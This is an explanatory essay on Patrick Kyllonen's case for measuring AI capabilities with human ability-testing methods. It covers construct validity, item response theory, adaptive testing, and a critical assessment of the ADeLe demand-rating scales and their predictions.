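# Patrick Kyllonen's case for measuring AI capabilities with the methods of human ability testing

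## Kyllonen's proposal and the ideas it takes from human testing

Patrick Kyllonen is a psychometrician, a specialist in measuring mental attributes, at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL examinations. He has proposed, at first alone and later with co-authors, that researchers examine AI systems with the methods psychologists use to measure human abilities. Those methods start from the idea of a construct, an attribute such as reasoning ability that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour on tests. AI developers have mostly instead run a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems called items, and published the percentage it gets right. These scores are enough to rank systems on the benchmark, but they are much less useful for finding out what a system can do.

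The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Kyllonen co-wrote, points out that nobody can use this figure to estimate the model's chance of solving a single AIME problem, even a very easy or a very hard one. The figure also extrapolates poorly to other mathematics benchmarks. This is because an average depends on the items as much as on the system. Suppose a system solves every problem below a certain difficulty and none above it. It would score 90% on a test with nine problems below that difficulty and one above, but 10% on a test with one below and nine above.

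*Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a second paper that Kyllonen co-wrote, raises the same problem about medicine. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. The other 14.3% could reflect gaps in the model, momentary lapses or badly written questions, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them. *Position* recommends estimating the system's medical ability instead, perhaps in parts such as the ability to diagnose common diseases. An ability in this sense is a property of the test-taker, measured on the same scale as the difficulty of the test items. Psychometricians place both on one scale using a family of models called item response theory.

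Kyllonen studied people for decades before he turned to AI. He received his doctorate in educational psychology from Stanford in 1984 and held a faculty post at the University of Georgia, according to the Committee on Assessment of 21st Century Skills' *Biographical Sketches*. He was also technical director of the Manpower and Personnel Division at the Air Force Research Laboratory before he joined ETS in 1999, according to the speaker biographies in the National Academies' *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015). Some of his research was on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while processing it. In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) tested more than 2,100 people across four studies and estimated the correlation between working-memory capacity and reasoning ability at .80 to .90, where 1 would be a perfect positive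 correlation.

Kyllonen has said little about AI evaluation. In 2021 he was sole author of *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter reviewing the human-abilities literature for a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Zhuang and colleagues, eight authors in all, argue for adaptive testing, in which the tester chooses items to suit each test-taker, in a paper published in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference in 2025. The paper by Zhou and colleagues had twenty-five authors as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The strong claims, that human-testing methods can explain and predict what AI systems do, appear in the joint papers. The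 chapter is more modest, but in it Kyllonen sets out which human constructs he would carry over to machines, and why.

### From test scores to abilities

People who do well on one cognitive test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or paper folding. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on any two cognitive tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. Kyllonen notes that in PISA, the OECD's international survey of school students, scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at .8 to .9.

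Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining a table of such correlations with a smaller number of underlying factors. In the simplest case there is one factor, *g*, and each person's standardised score on test *i* equals λᵢ*g* plus a remainder specific to that test. The test's loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly the test reflects the factor. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* equals λᵢλⱼ, so two tests with loadings of .9 and .8 should correlate at .72. The analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations, and adds a factor for any cluster of tests that correlate with one another more than a single factor can explain.

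Spearman thought one general factor, plus something specific to each test, was enough to explain test scores. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students and found seven narrower abilities, including verbal comprehension, number facility and spatial visualisation. Later analysts showed that a hierarchy accommodates both findings. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which merges the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of 460 data sets. Models in this family broadly share a structure, with a general factor at the top, about ten broad abilities beneath it and some 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the variance between people on any given test, equivalent to loadings of roughly .55 to .84.

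Kyllonen presents the CHC model as open to dispute. He reports the criticisms that it contains too many abilities based on too little replication, and that its users play down the general factor even though it often accounts for more of the variance than the broad abilities do. Godfrey Thomson argued as early as 1916 that the positive manifold could arise without a general factor if every test drew on an overlapping sample of many small mental "bonds". A rival hierarchy fits some data sets slightly better, though Wendy Johnson, who helped to build it, conceded that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". Kyllonen judges that CHC and its relatives may still be comprehensive, succinct and transparent enough to serve as a taxonomy, which is probably all he needs for choosing what to test in a machine. A taxonomy at least gives a reason for testing one thing and leaving out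 another, which a collection of benchmarks usually lacks.

### Which abilities to test in a machine

The OECD wanted a practical way to tell policy makers what AI and robots could and could not do, and its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* was the first step towards one. Kyllonen recommends measuring AI at the level of the broad abilities. He gives most weight to four of them and proposes two that Carroll's survey did not include.

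| Ability | What it covers | A sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Inductive, deductive and quantitative reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of figures and apply it |
| Crystallised intelligence | Acquired cultural knowledge, in practice close to verbal ability | Supply the missing words in a paragraph |
| Spatial ability | Perceiving and mentally transforming shapes | Picture a painted block cut into 27 cubes and count those with exactly one painted side |
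| Idea production | Fluency and creativity | List what would happen if people did not have to eat |
| Emotional intelligence (proposed) | Perceiving, understanding and managing emotions | Say what a man who is good with appliances feels when he cannot get his new phone to work |
| Collaboration and communication (proposed) | Working with others towards a joint result | Reach a group decision when each member holds different facts |

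Kyllonen's case for emotional intelligence is stronger than his case for collaboration, because it rests on the same kind of evidence as the older abilities. Researchers gave people emotional tests alongside CHC-type tests and found a distinct broad factor. Kyllonen would count only performance tests, not ratings. For collaboration, he relies on research showing that some teams outperform others across many tasks for reasons unrelated to the ability of their individual members. In 2021 he was unsure whether anyone could set up a scenario to test collaboration in a machine.

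Kyllonen also explains why he leaves some abilities out. Tests of processing speed are mostly timed, easy versions of other tests, such as simple synonym judgements, and he doubts that timing a machine on them would add much. Hearing, smell and touch seem to him too perceptual, or outside the focus of a study of cognition. He also thinks psychomotor ability (physical coordination) may be less central, which fits poorly with a project that covered robots as well as software.

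Kyllonen would drop Carroll's general memory and learning factor. The memory tasks that psychologists have devised are rather arbitrary, and scores on them do not relate uniquely to educational outcomes. Technology has also made it less necessary to memorise strings of words and symbols. And working memory correlates so highly with fluid intelligence that a separate test of it may be redundant. Zhou and colleagues likewise judge working memory and processing speed to be of little use as constructs for AI. Kyllonen's own 1990 research supports the redundancy argument for people, but the argument applies to machines only if reasoning and working memory also go together in them. In the closing discussion of the OECD volume, however, Stuart Elliott links one of the revolutions in AI, the one in learning, to Carroll's memory and learning factor.

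Kyllonen cites O*NET, the US Department of Labor's system for describing occupations, as evidence that an abilities framework can work outside testing. Eight analysts rate each of more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, judging how important each ability is to the job and what level of it the job requires. The cognitive abilities on the list largely match those of CHC, though emotional intelligence and collaboration are missing. Kyllonen reasons that if analysts can rate what a job demands, they could perhaps rate what a machine can do in the same terms, and users could then compare the two. But O*NET has no track record of rating what machines can do, which is a different task from rating what jobs require. The OECD later rated AI against human abilities, introducing nine indicators of AI capability in 2025, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against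 human skills*.

### What can go wrong in reading a score

A test meant to measure an ability may not actually measure it. Psychometricians address this problem through construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct. Samuel Messick, also of ETS, gave the idea its broad modern form. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, scores on a set of mathematics problems might support the conclusion that a test-taker can do school algebra, but not that the test-taker reasons well.

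Kyllonen picks three concepts from this tradition that he thinks are useful for machine intelligence. He explains them only with human examples, so the AI examples below are not his.

Construct-irrelevant variance arises when something other than the construct affects the score. For example, a mathematics test full of diagrams is unfair to a candidate with poor sight. AI benchmarks can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a practice in which a benchmark designer packs ten simple additions into one item and gives credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets 95% of single additions right, with independent errors, would pass only about 60% of these items (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though the arithmetic is no harder.

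Teaching to the test targets incidental features of a particular test, which raises scores without improving the ability being measured. The obvious example in AI is contamination, where benchmark questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training text. Messick's concept of construct-irrelevant variance would also cover this, since he counts familiar test material as a source of irrelevant easiness. Kyllonen adds that it can be detected by checking whether performance on the suspect test is inconsistent with performance on related ones.

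The third concept, construct underrepresentation, applies when a test measures only part of the construct. Vocabulary is a good indicator of verbal ability, but verbal ability also includes understanding paragraphs. Similarly, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so no item requires a written proof, and anyone who reads an AIME average as "mathematical ability" leaves out a large part of mathematics.

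### From correlation to transfer

The chapter's most consequential idea comes in a few lines near its end, where Kyllonen writes that a good measure of an ability gives reliable scores, loads highly on the factor and correlates highly with other measures of the same factor. He then connects these statistics with the transfer of skills: "Two tasks that are highly correlated should share common skills." When the correlation is low, the tasks have less in common, and he would expect training on one to help less with the other.

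An ability score would be worth having because it would support this inference, which a percentage on a benchmark does not. If figure puzzles, arithmetic problems and logical deductions all draw on fluid intelligence, a tester can give a few of them and estimate performance on the rest, including tasks that nobody has tried yet.

The correlations behind this approach come from people and may not hold for machines. In slides dated February 2021, *Example Cognitive Ability Items From Intelligence Testing and Educational Measurement*, Kyllonen (2021) put three reasoning tasks side by side and labelled them "superficially different but highly correlated in humans". A factor summarises how people differ from one another, and people are alike in many ways that no test records, from the structure of their brains to the order in which they learn things. One explanation Kyllonen reports for the high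 correlation between fluid and crystallised intelligence is that students use reasoning to build up their verbal knowledge. A language model acquires its vocabulary by training on enormous quantities of text, so there is no obvious reason why the same link should hold. Zhou and colleagues observe that AI systems may solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic, which would be surprising in a person. If the human correlations do not hold for some group of tasks, a machine's high score on figure puzzles is evidence that it can do figure puzzles, and perhaps of nothing wider. Checking whether they hold requires giving the tests to many AI systems and examining how the scores correlate, because human data cannot answer the question.

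Kyllonen's 2021 chapter contains no results from machines. He concludes that frameworks such as Carroll's are "likely to be useful" for evaluating machine abilities, and that abilities could "potentially" serve as constructs on which to collect ratings of machines. He acknowledges many differences between human and machine intelligence and suggests that the vocabulary of testing may help clarify the issues. He lists measurement invariance among the concepts that may prove helpful. This is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups, so that their scores can be compared. He does not ask whether it holds between people and machines.

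## Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Kyllonen's chapter recommends measuring abilities but gives no procedure for calculating an ability from a machine's answers. Two papers he later co-wrote each supply a procedure that places an AI system's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale. Zhuang and colleagues infer difficulty from how a group of models answers the item. Zhou and colleagues have an AI model read the item and rate what it demands, partly to avoid weaknesses they see in the other method. Kyllonen and his ETS colleague Jiyun Zu are co-authors of both papers, so neither paper can be taken as Kyllonen's own view where the two conflict.

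### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability *P* that a test-taker answers an item correctly. Zhuang and colleagues use a common version with three parameters for each item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The guessing factor, *c*, is the chance that a test-taker with almost no ability gets the item right, perhaps 0.25 for a question with four options.

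If items have *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.25, a model with an ability of 1 has about a 0.86 chance of success on an item of difficulty 0. On an item of difficulty 2, its chance is about 0.39, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

The abilities and item parameters are unknown at the start, so researchers collect right and wrong answers from many models, then search for the values that make those answers most probable.

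The fitted parameters can reveal faulty items. An item's discrimination should be positive. A negative value means that abler models are more likely to fail the item, and one likely cause is a wrong answer key, which marks correct answers as wrong. Zhuang and colleagues cite an inspection of 60 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The item with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and its official answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to an annotation error.

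The guessing factor may help to detect contamination. Zhuang and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and put answers or hints for one half into the models' prompts. The estimated guessing factors were significantly higher for the leaked items. An answer in the prompt is a much stronger form of contamination than one that appeared once in the training data, so the method may miss milder cases.

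### Adaptive testing

Evaluating one model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time or about $10,000 in access fees, according to Zhuang and colleagues. Adaptive testing reduces the number of items by choosing each one based on the model's answers so far. If a model fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and passes one of difficulty 0.6, its ability probably lies between those values, so the next item's difficulty should too.

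After each answer, the program re-estimates ability and looks for the item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate. If guessing is ruled out, this equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P*, the model's chance of success, is one half. For a model with an ability of 1 and items with *a* = 1.5, an item of difficulty 1 has an information value of 0.56 and an item of difficulty 4 only 0.02. The model will almost certainly fail the harder item, so its answer would reveal little about its ability. Twenty items at 0.56 each would reduce the standard error of the ability estimate to about 0.3.

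The number of items this saves is less certain. In a simulation, Zhuang and colleagues matched the precision of random sampling with at most 20% of the items. But they used the same kind of IRT model to generate the answers and to estimate ability, which favours the method. With real answers from 20 language models on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they needed about 60% of the items to get the best match to the full benchmark's ranking. They also cite an earlier study in which 50 items out of nearly 1,000 gave a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full results, so a rough ranking may need far fewer items than an exact one.

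### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues call their system ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". In the preprint they describe 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

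An item can have very different levels on different rubrics. In a classic test of reasoning about other minds, Sally looks for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This item might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues record guessability separately, as the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options scores 75%.

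GPT-4o received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. It rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each rubric, with three of them rating each item. They met to discuss items on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

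Agreement was measured with r_WG, an index that compares the spread of ratings on an item with the spread that random choice would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good. Before the meeting, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, with rubric averages ranging from 0.70 for social-science knowledge to 0.91. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. The preprint's results section labels the GPT-4o figures Spearman correlations, which measure whether two raters put items in the same order. They are probably r_WG values, as the methods section and an earlier passage label them.

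The choice of index matters because r_WG can be high even when ratings differ by a level. Ratings chosen at random from six levels have a variance of about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so their r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.92, or about 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore have missed the human consensus by one level on four items out of five and still averaged 0.86. The figures are good evidence that its ratings were close to the human ones, but weaker evidence that it ordered the items as people would.

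### From ratings to an ability

Most items make several demands on a model. If a model fails a physics problem that also requires difficult logic, the logic may be the reason. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure an ability using only items that have no higher demand of another kind. To measure natural-science knowledge at level 4, they use items rated 4 for natural science and 4 or less on every other rubric. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. They define the model's ability as the level at which its chance of success is 50%, but calculate it as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number when the curve starts close to 100%.

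Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has a natural-science ability of 4.3, based on the 3,785 items that qualify for the curve. This means it has an even chance of answering an item at level 4.3 correctly, and its chances fall as items get harder. Its accuracy on these items is 62%. Zhou and colleagues consider adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items. Accuracy would fall below 40%, but ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

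This works because the fit gives every level equal weight however many items it contains, except that levels with fewer than 100 items count for less. But copying items is a weak test. New level-5 science items that also required level-5 logic would still qualify, and Llama might well do worse on them. Zhou and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on how the demands correlate within the battery.

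Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They applied the rating method to a different list of 18 capabilities and estimated a model's levels from all its answers together, without discarding items. Because items that demanded a lot of one capability tended to demand a lot of others, the data gave little basis for separating the 16 capabilities they had retained, so they merged them into eight.

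### Abilities relative to other models

An IRT ability has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave θ − *b*, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the average ability of the sampled models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those models. If researchers recalibrated with a stronger group, whose average was 2 on the old scale with the same spread, the same model would score −0.4 even though it hadn't changed.

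This makes IRT scales population-dependent. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team, which developed the general scales, criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index for this. The research organisation Epoch AI built the index by applying IRT to many models and benchmarks. The index puts all the models on one scale, but that scale can shift as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks.

Zhuang and colleagues point out that two scales can still be linked through anchor items, which both groups have answered, much as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. The anchor items must keep their relative difficulty from one group to the next, but Zhuang and colleagues also say that item characteristics are often specific to the group tested. Comparing 9.12 with 9.9, for example, is easy for people but has confused language models. A new generation of models could differ from the last in the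 same way.

The disagreement between the papers is about how alike AI systems are. Zhuang and colleagues argue that models share enough in their architecture, training method and training data for one set of item parameters to serve many of them. Zhou and colleagues think the population of models changes too fast for that. They cite two factor analyses of language models, published months apart, one of which found three factors and the other a single factor. The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, because it produces no differences between them. This seems a more serious objection than the shifting zero, because linking cannot recover an ability that never showed up in the data. IRT has a related problem, because it cannot determine an item's difficulty if every model passes the item or every model fails it.

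In the position paper's short passage on alternative views, Zhuang and colleagues expect adaptive testing to take time to gain acceptance. They leave open whether psychometric principles fully apply to AI or whether the field needs a new discipline of "Machine Psychometrics".

Standard IRT also cannot place a new item until some test-takers have answered it. The general scales can, because GPT-4o rates an item from its text alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge one exception within the IRT family, the linear logistic test model, which can handle new items because it calculates an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands. But it gives each test-taker only one ability, and its weights still depend on the group used to estimate them. The general scales improve on it by rating new items and giving each AI model a separate profile based only on that model's answers.

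### How absolute the general scales are

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as not only independent of other models but also ratio scales, like length in metres, with a true zero and meaningful ratios, so that an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They take doubling the level to mean that the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) should halve.

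This does not fit the curves they use. When an item's level equals a model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of success, so the log odds are zero. Half of zero is still zero, so Llama would also have a 50% chance on natural-science items at level 8.6, twice its ability. The fitted curve puts its chance far lower. Equal steps do have a consistent meaning on a logistic curve, since each additional level lowers the log odds by the same amount, but that only makes the scale an interval scale, like Celsius.

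As a rule of thumb, they also suggest that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) should be able to solve an item at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They arrived at this rule by comparing the knowledge levels with rates of educational attainment, then extended it to the other scales so that a given level would mean the same thing on all of them.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested the rule against human results in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. Their team includes several of the original authors, but not Kyllonen. They rated items from school surveys and reasoning tests, and asked AI models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. If the rule held, each extra level would divide that share by 10. They found a divisor of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5.1 for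 knowledge. For comprehension it was about 1, so the higher levels were barely harder for people.

The exact divisors should be treated with caution because the world-population figures are AI estimates. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving models a subgroup's success rates and asking them to estimate the full sample's. On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates correlated with the true rates at above .92. On TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science, they correlated at only about .5 to .7, compared with about .83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Even so, a range from 1 to 32 is hard to reconcile with a common unit. Without a common unit, the rule for selecting items is also questionable, since it assumes that level 4 in logic and level 4 in science are comparable. Prunty and colleagues, who also include members of the original team, do not treat a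 given level as equivalent across capabilities or claim that it matches a fixed proportion of people.

Another problem is that the ability estimates for the strongest models depend on an artificial data point. Zhou and colleagues assume that success has fallen to zero at level 20, and they give this point half the total weight when fitting the curve. It makes little difference to Llama's 4.3, because Llama's success rate drops below 50% within the levels tested. But suppose a model gets 80% right at every level from 1 to 5. We can't tell from its answers where its success rate would fall to 50%. A least-squares fit with the artificial point at level 20 gives an ability of about 8.4, and moving the point to level 10 cuts this to about 5.9.

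Abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on the chosen anchor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good items at level 5 and above, and they propose a second rubric that divides the top category into levels from 5 to 10+. These finer levels are needed more now than when the preprint appeared, because the best models are well ahead of those it covers, which go up to OpenAI's o1.

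Finally, the scales depend on the rater. GPT-4o rated the items, helped to screen them for quality, helped to grade the answers, and was also one of the 15 models tested. Prunty and colleagues defend using AI raters by arguing that the rater only applies a rubric written by human experts. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, since a rater may correctly rate a problem as needing graduate-level physics without being able to solve it, but it does not show that different raters would apply the rubric the same way.

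Prunty and colleagues' results suggest that different raters might not give the same ratings. They compared ratings from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and dropped two of their 18 capabilities because agreement was poor. On the other 16, rank correlations ran from .38 to .81, even though the two raters were within one level on at least 74% of items for every capability. GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini gave higher ones for semantic memory. Their rubrics differ from ADeLe's, so the ADeLe ratings may be more consistent. But if a new rater scored every item one level higher, every model's ability would rise by about one level with no change in its answers. Prunty and colleagues average the two raters' scores to reduce this kind of bias, whereas the ADeLe levels come from a single version of GPT-4o.

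## What the scales explain and how well they predict unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that demand ratings have no true values to check them against. They treat predictive power as a further test, because ratings that capture what makes items hard should help predict which items a model will get right. They also use the ratings to explain what benchmarks measure and why models fail.

Their evidence comes from 15 language models' answers to the 16,108 rated items. The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, where a task is one part of a benchmark, such as its physics questions. Six of the models came from OpenAI and five from Meta's Llama family. The other four were small "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models to imitate its reasoning model R1. The newest models belong to the generation of OpenAI's o1, from around the end of 2024, so the results provide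 little direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues assess benchmarks for sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive benchmark captures all the relevant aspects of what it is meant to measure, which in practice means that its items span a wide range of levels of the intended ability. A specific benchmark captures only those aspects. For example, a sensitive logic test would include easy, moderate and hard problems, and a specific one wouldn't require knowledge of chemistry.

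The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity. Its 408 items are supposed to measure logical reasoning, but they also demand a lot of nearly every other ability on the list except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model that does badly may have reasoned poorly, misread the passage or lacked a fact.

Zhou and colleagues call three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, insensitive because they have a narrow range of demands. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time. The ratings can show that the items vary little in logic or arithmetic, but not that they vary little in how hard the reasoning about time is. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that TimeDial and TimeQA may be too easy, since their ratings are low on every scale. But they meant to include only benchmarks on which leading models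 scored below 75%, though they may have applied this rule to whole collections of benchmarks. If strong models did fail many TimeDial and TimeQA items, something the scales don't rate made those items hard.

The ratings also bear on the dispute about whether AI can reason. The ADeLe Team reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School says this resolves the dispute, and that AI can reason "but only to a point". Differences in difficulty explain how both scores can be right, but a success rate at a given demand level cannot rule out some sceptics' view that models succeed by matching patterns from their training data.

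### What the profiles show about models

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of an ability profile with a model whose four abilities are at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives (1, −2, 3, 2). The model has more than enough of three abilities but is two levels short on the second, so they predict it will fail and attribute the failure to that shortfall. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the model an even chance of meeting that demand.

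Comparing two lists of numbers does not establish a cause, though Zhou and colleagues call this a causal explanation. A stronger test, which they did not run, would be to rewrite items so that only one demand changed, then check whether success changed as the profile predicted.

Across the 15 models, knowledge mostly increases with model size, measured in parameters (the values adjusted in training), but the gains shrink among the largest models. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model is only slightly ahead of its 90-billion one on nearly all scales, with overall accuracy of 68% against 65%. The distilled models show the same pattern, but the evidence is only one pair of models in each of two families.

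The reasoning models (o1, its smaller version o1-mini, and the distilled models) have higher logical and quantitative abilities. They are also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, and this is true even of a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues did not expect the result on modelling other minds and advise caution because it rests on only about 300 items.

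They suggest that these gains come from chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. But they prompted the other models to work in steps too. The reasoning models differed in their training and could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, against 2,000 for the others. Testing the Qwen models before distillation would have shown more directly what the training changed, but the study did not include them. Reasoning training probably helps, since the pattern appears in both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models, but these results can't separate its effect from that of longer answers.

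The ADeLe Team has since extended the profiles to 21 models. In a post, it reports that GPT-5, like o1, improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users intend. However, the shortage of very hard items makes GPT-5's limits uncertain, as it did with o1.

### Predicting individual answers

To predict success on single items, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors, which are models that estimate whether an AI system will answer a given item correctly. Their main assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logic rating is above 3, and the forest averages the trees' estimates of the chance of success. They trained a separate forest for each AI model on that model's right and wrong answers, with each item's 18 demand ratings and guessability figure as inputs.

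They compared it with two assessors that use the item's wording instead. One is a random forest that receives an average of the item's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words' meanings. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full text.

They report two measures of prediction. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that an assessor predicts a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen item the model got right than on a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error measures how far the predicted chances are from the actual success rates. If an assessor predicts 80% success on a group of items and the model solves 70% of them, the gap is 0.10. The calibration error averages these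 gaps over ten groups of predictions.

An assessor needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC. If it predicted a model's average accuracy for every item, its calibration error on familiar tasks would be close to zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every item would get the same prediction.

The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

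| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.84 (0.043) |
| Tasks withheld from training | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.79 (0.075) |
| Benchmarks withheld from training | 0.75 (0.037) | 0.48 (0.114) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separate successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model does, but they give more accurate probabilities of success. Once the items have ratings, training the forest on them takes about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, whereas fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings have a clearer advantage on withheld, or out-of-distribution, benchmarks, where the embedding assessor does no better than chance.

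That advantage is much smaller for the reasoning models. For these models, the demand-based AUROC is 0.05 to 0.12 lower on withheld benchmarks than on withheld tasks, but for GPT-4o and the largest Llama it is less than 0.03 lower. On withheld benchmarks, the demand ratings have an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned assessor. For o1, the figures are 0.71 and 0.70. The demand ratings still give better-calibrated probabilities for o1, with a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.095, but their clearest advantage in telling successes from failures is on an older type of model.

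Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the battery. It has too few very hard items, and some benchmarks have combinations of demands that the others lack. They expect that a broader battery could make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar tasks, but they have not tested this.

The ADeLe Team's post gives a more favourable figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.88 also does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

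The comparison with the other assessors doesn't isolate the value of the 18 scales either. GPT-4o read and reasoned about every item to produce the ratings, while the embedding assessor only averaged the meanings of the words, ignoring their order, and the fine-tuned Llama is a much weaker model. Zhou and colleagues don't report a closer comparison, in which GPT-4o would give each item a single rating for overall difficulty and they would then measure how much the 18 separate ratings add.

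### What the predictor relies on

The random forest can use any pattern that links the ratings to past results. It does not receive the ability profile, so it never compares an ability with a demand. Its success shows that the ratings carry information about difficulty, but does not directly test the explanation in the four-ability example.

An appendix to the preprint describes an "algebraic" assessor that does make the comparison. For each scale it takes the model's ability *a* and the item's demand *d*, and calculates a chance of success:

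p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

It then combines the 18 results, along with the chance of guessing correctly, into a kind of average. Zhou and colleagues tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and a compromise between them. The geometric mean gives low values more influence, so one serious weakness lowers the average more.

In the four-ability example, the separate chances are about 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Ignoring guessing, their ordinary average is 0.67, their geometric mean is 0.52 and the compromise gives 0.57. All three methods give the model a better than even chance on an item that, according to the explanation, it should fail. With 18 scales, a single shortfall would usually lower the result even less.

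The compromise does best overall, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.106. It ranks items fairly well, but the percentages it predicts are inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for withheld tasks, so there is no evidence that comparing the profiles directly would work on new tasks.

They also tried logistic regression, which predicts success from a weighted sum of the ratings, and random forests with fewer inputs. The table compares their AUROCs.

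| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 19 inputs | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 inputs | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
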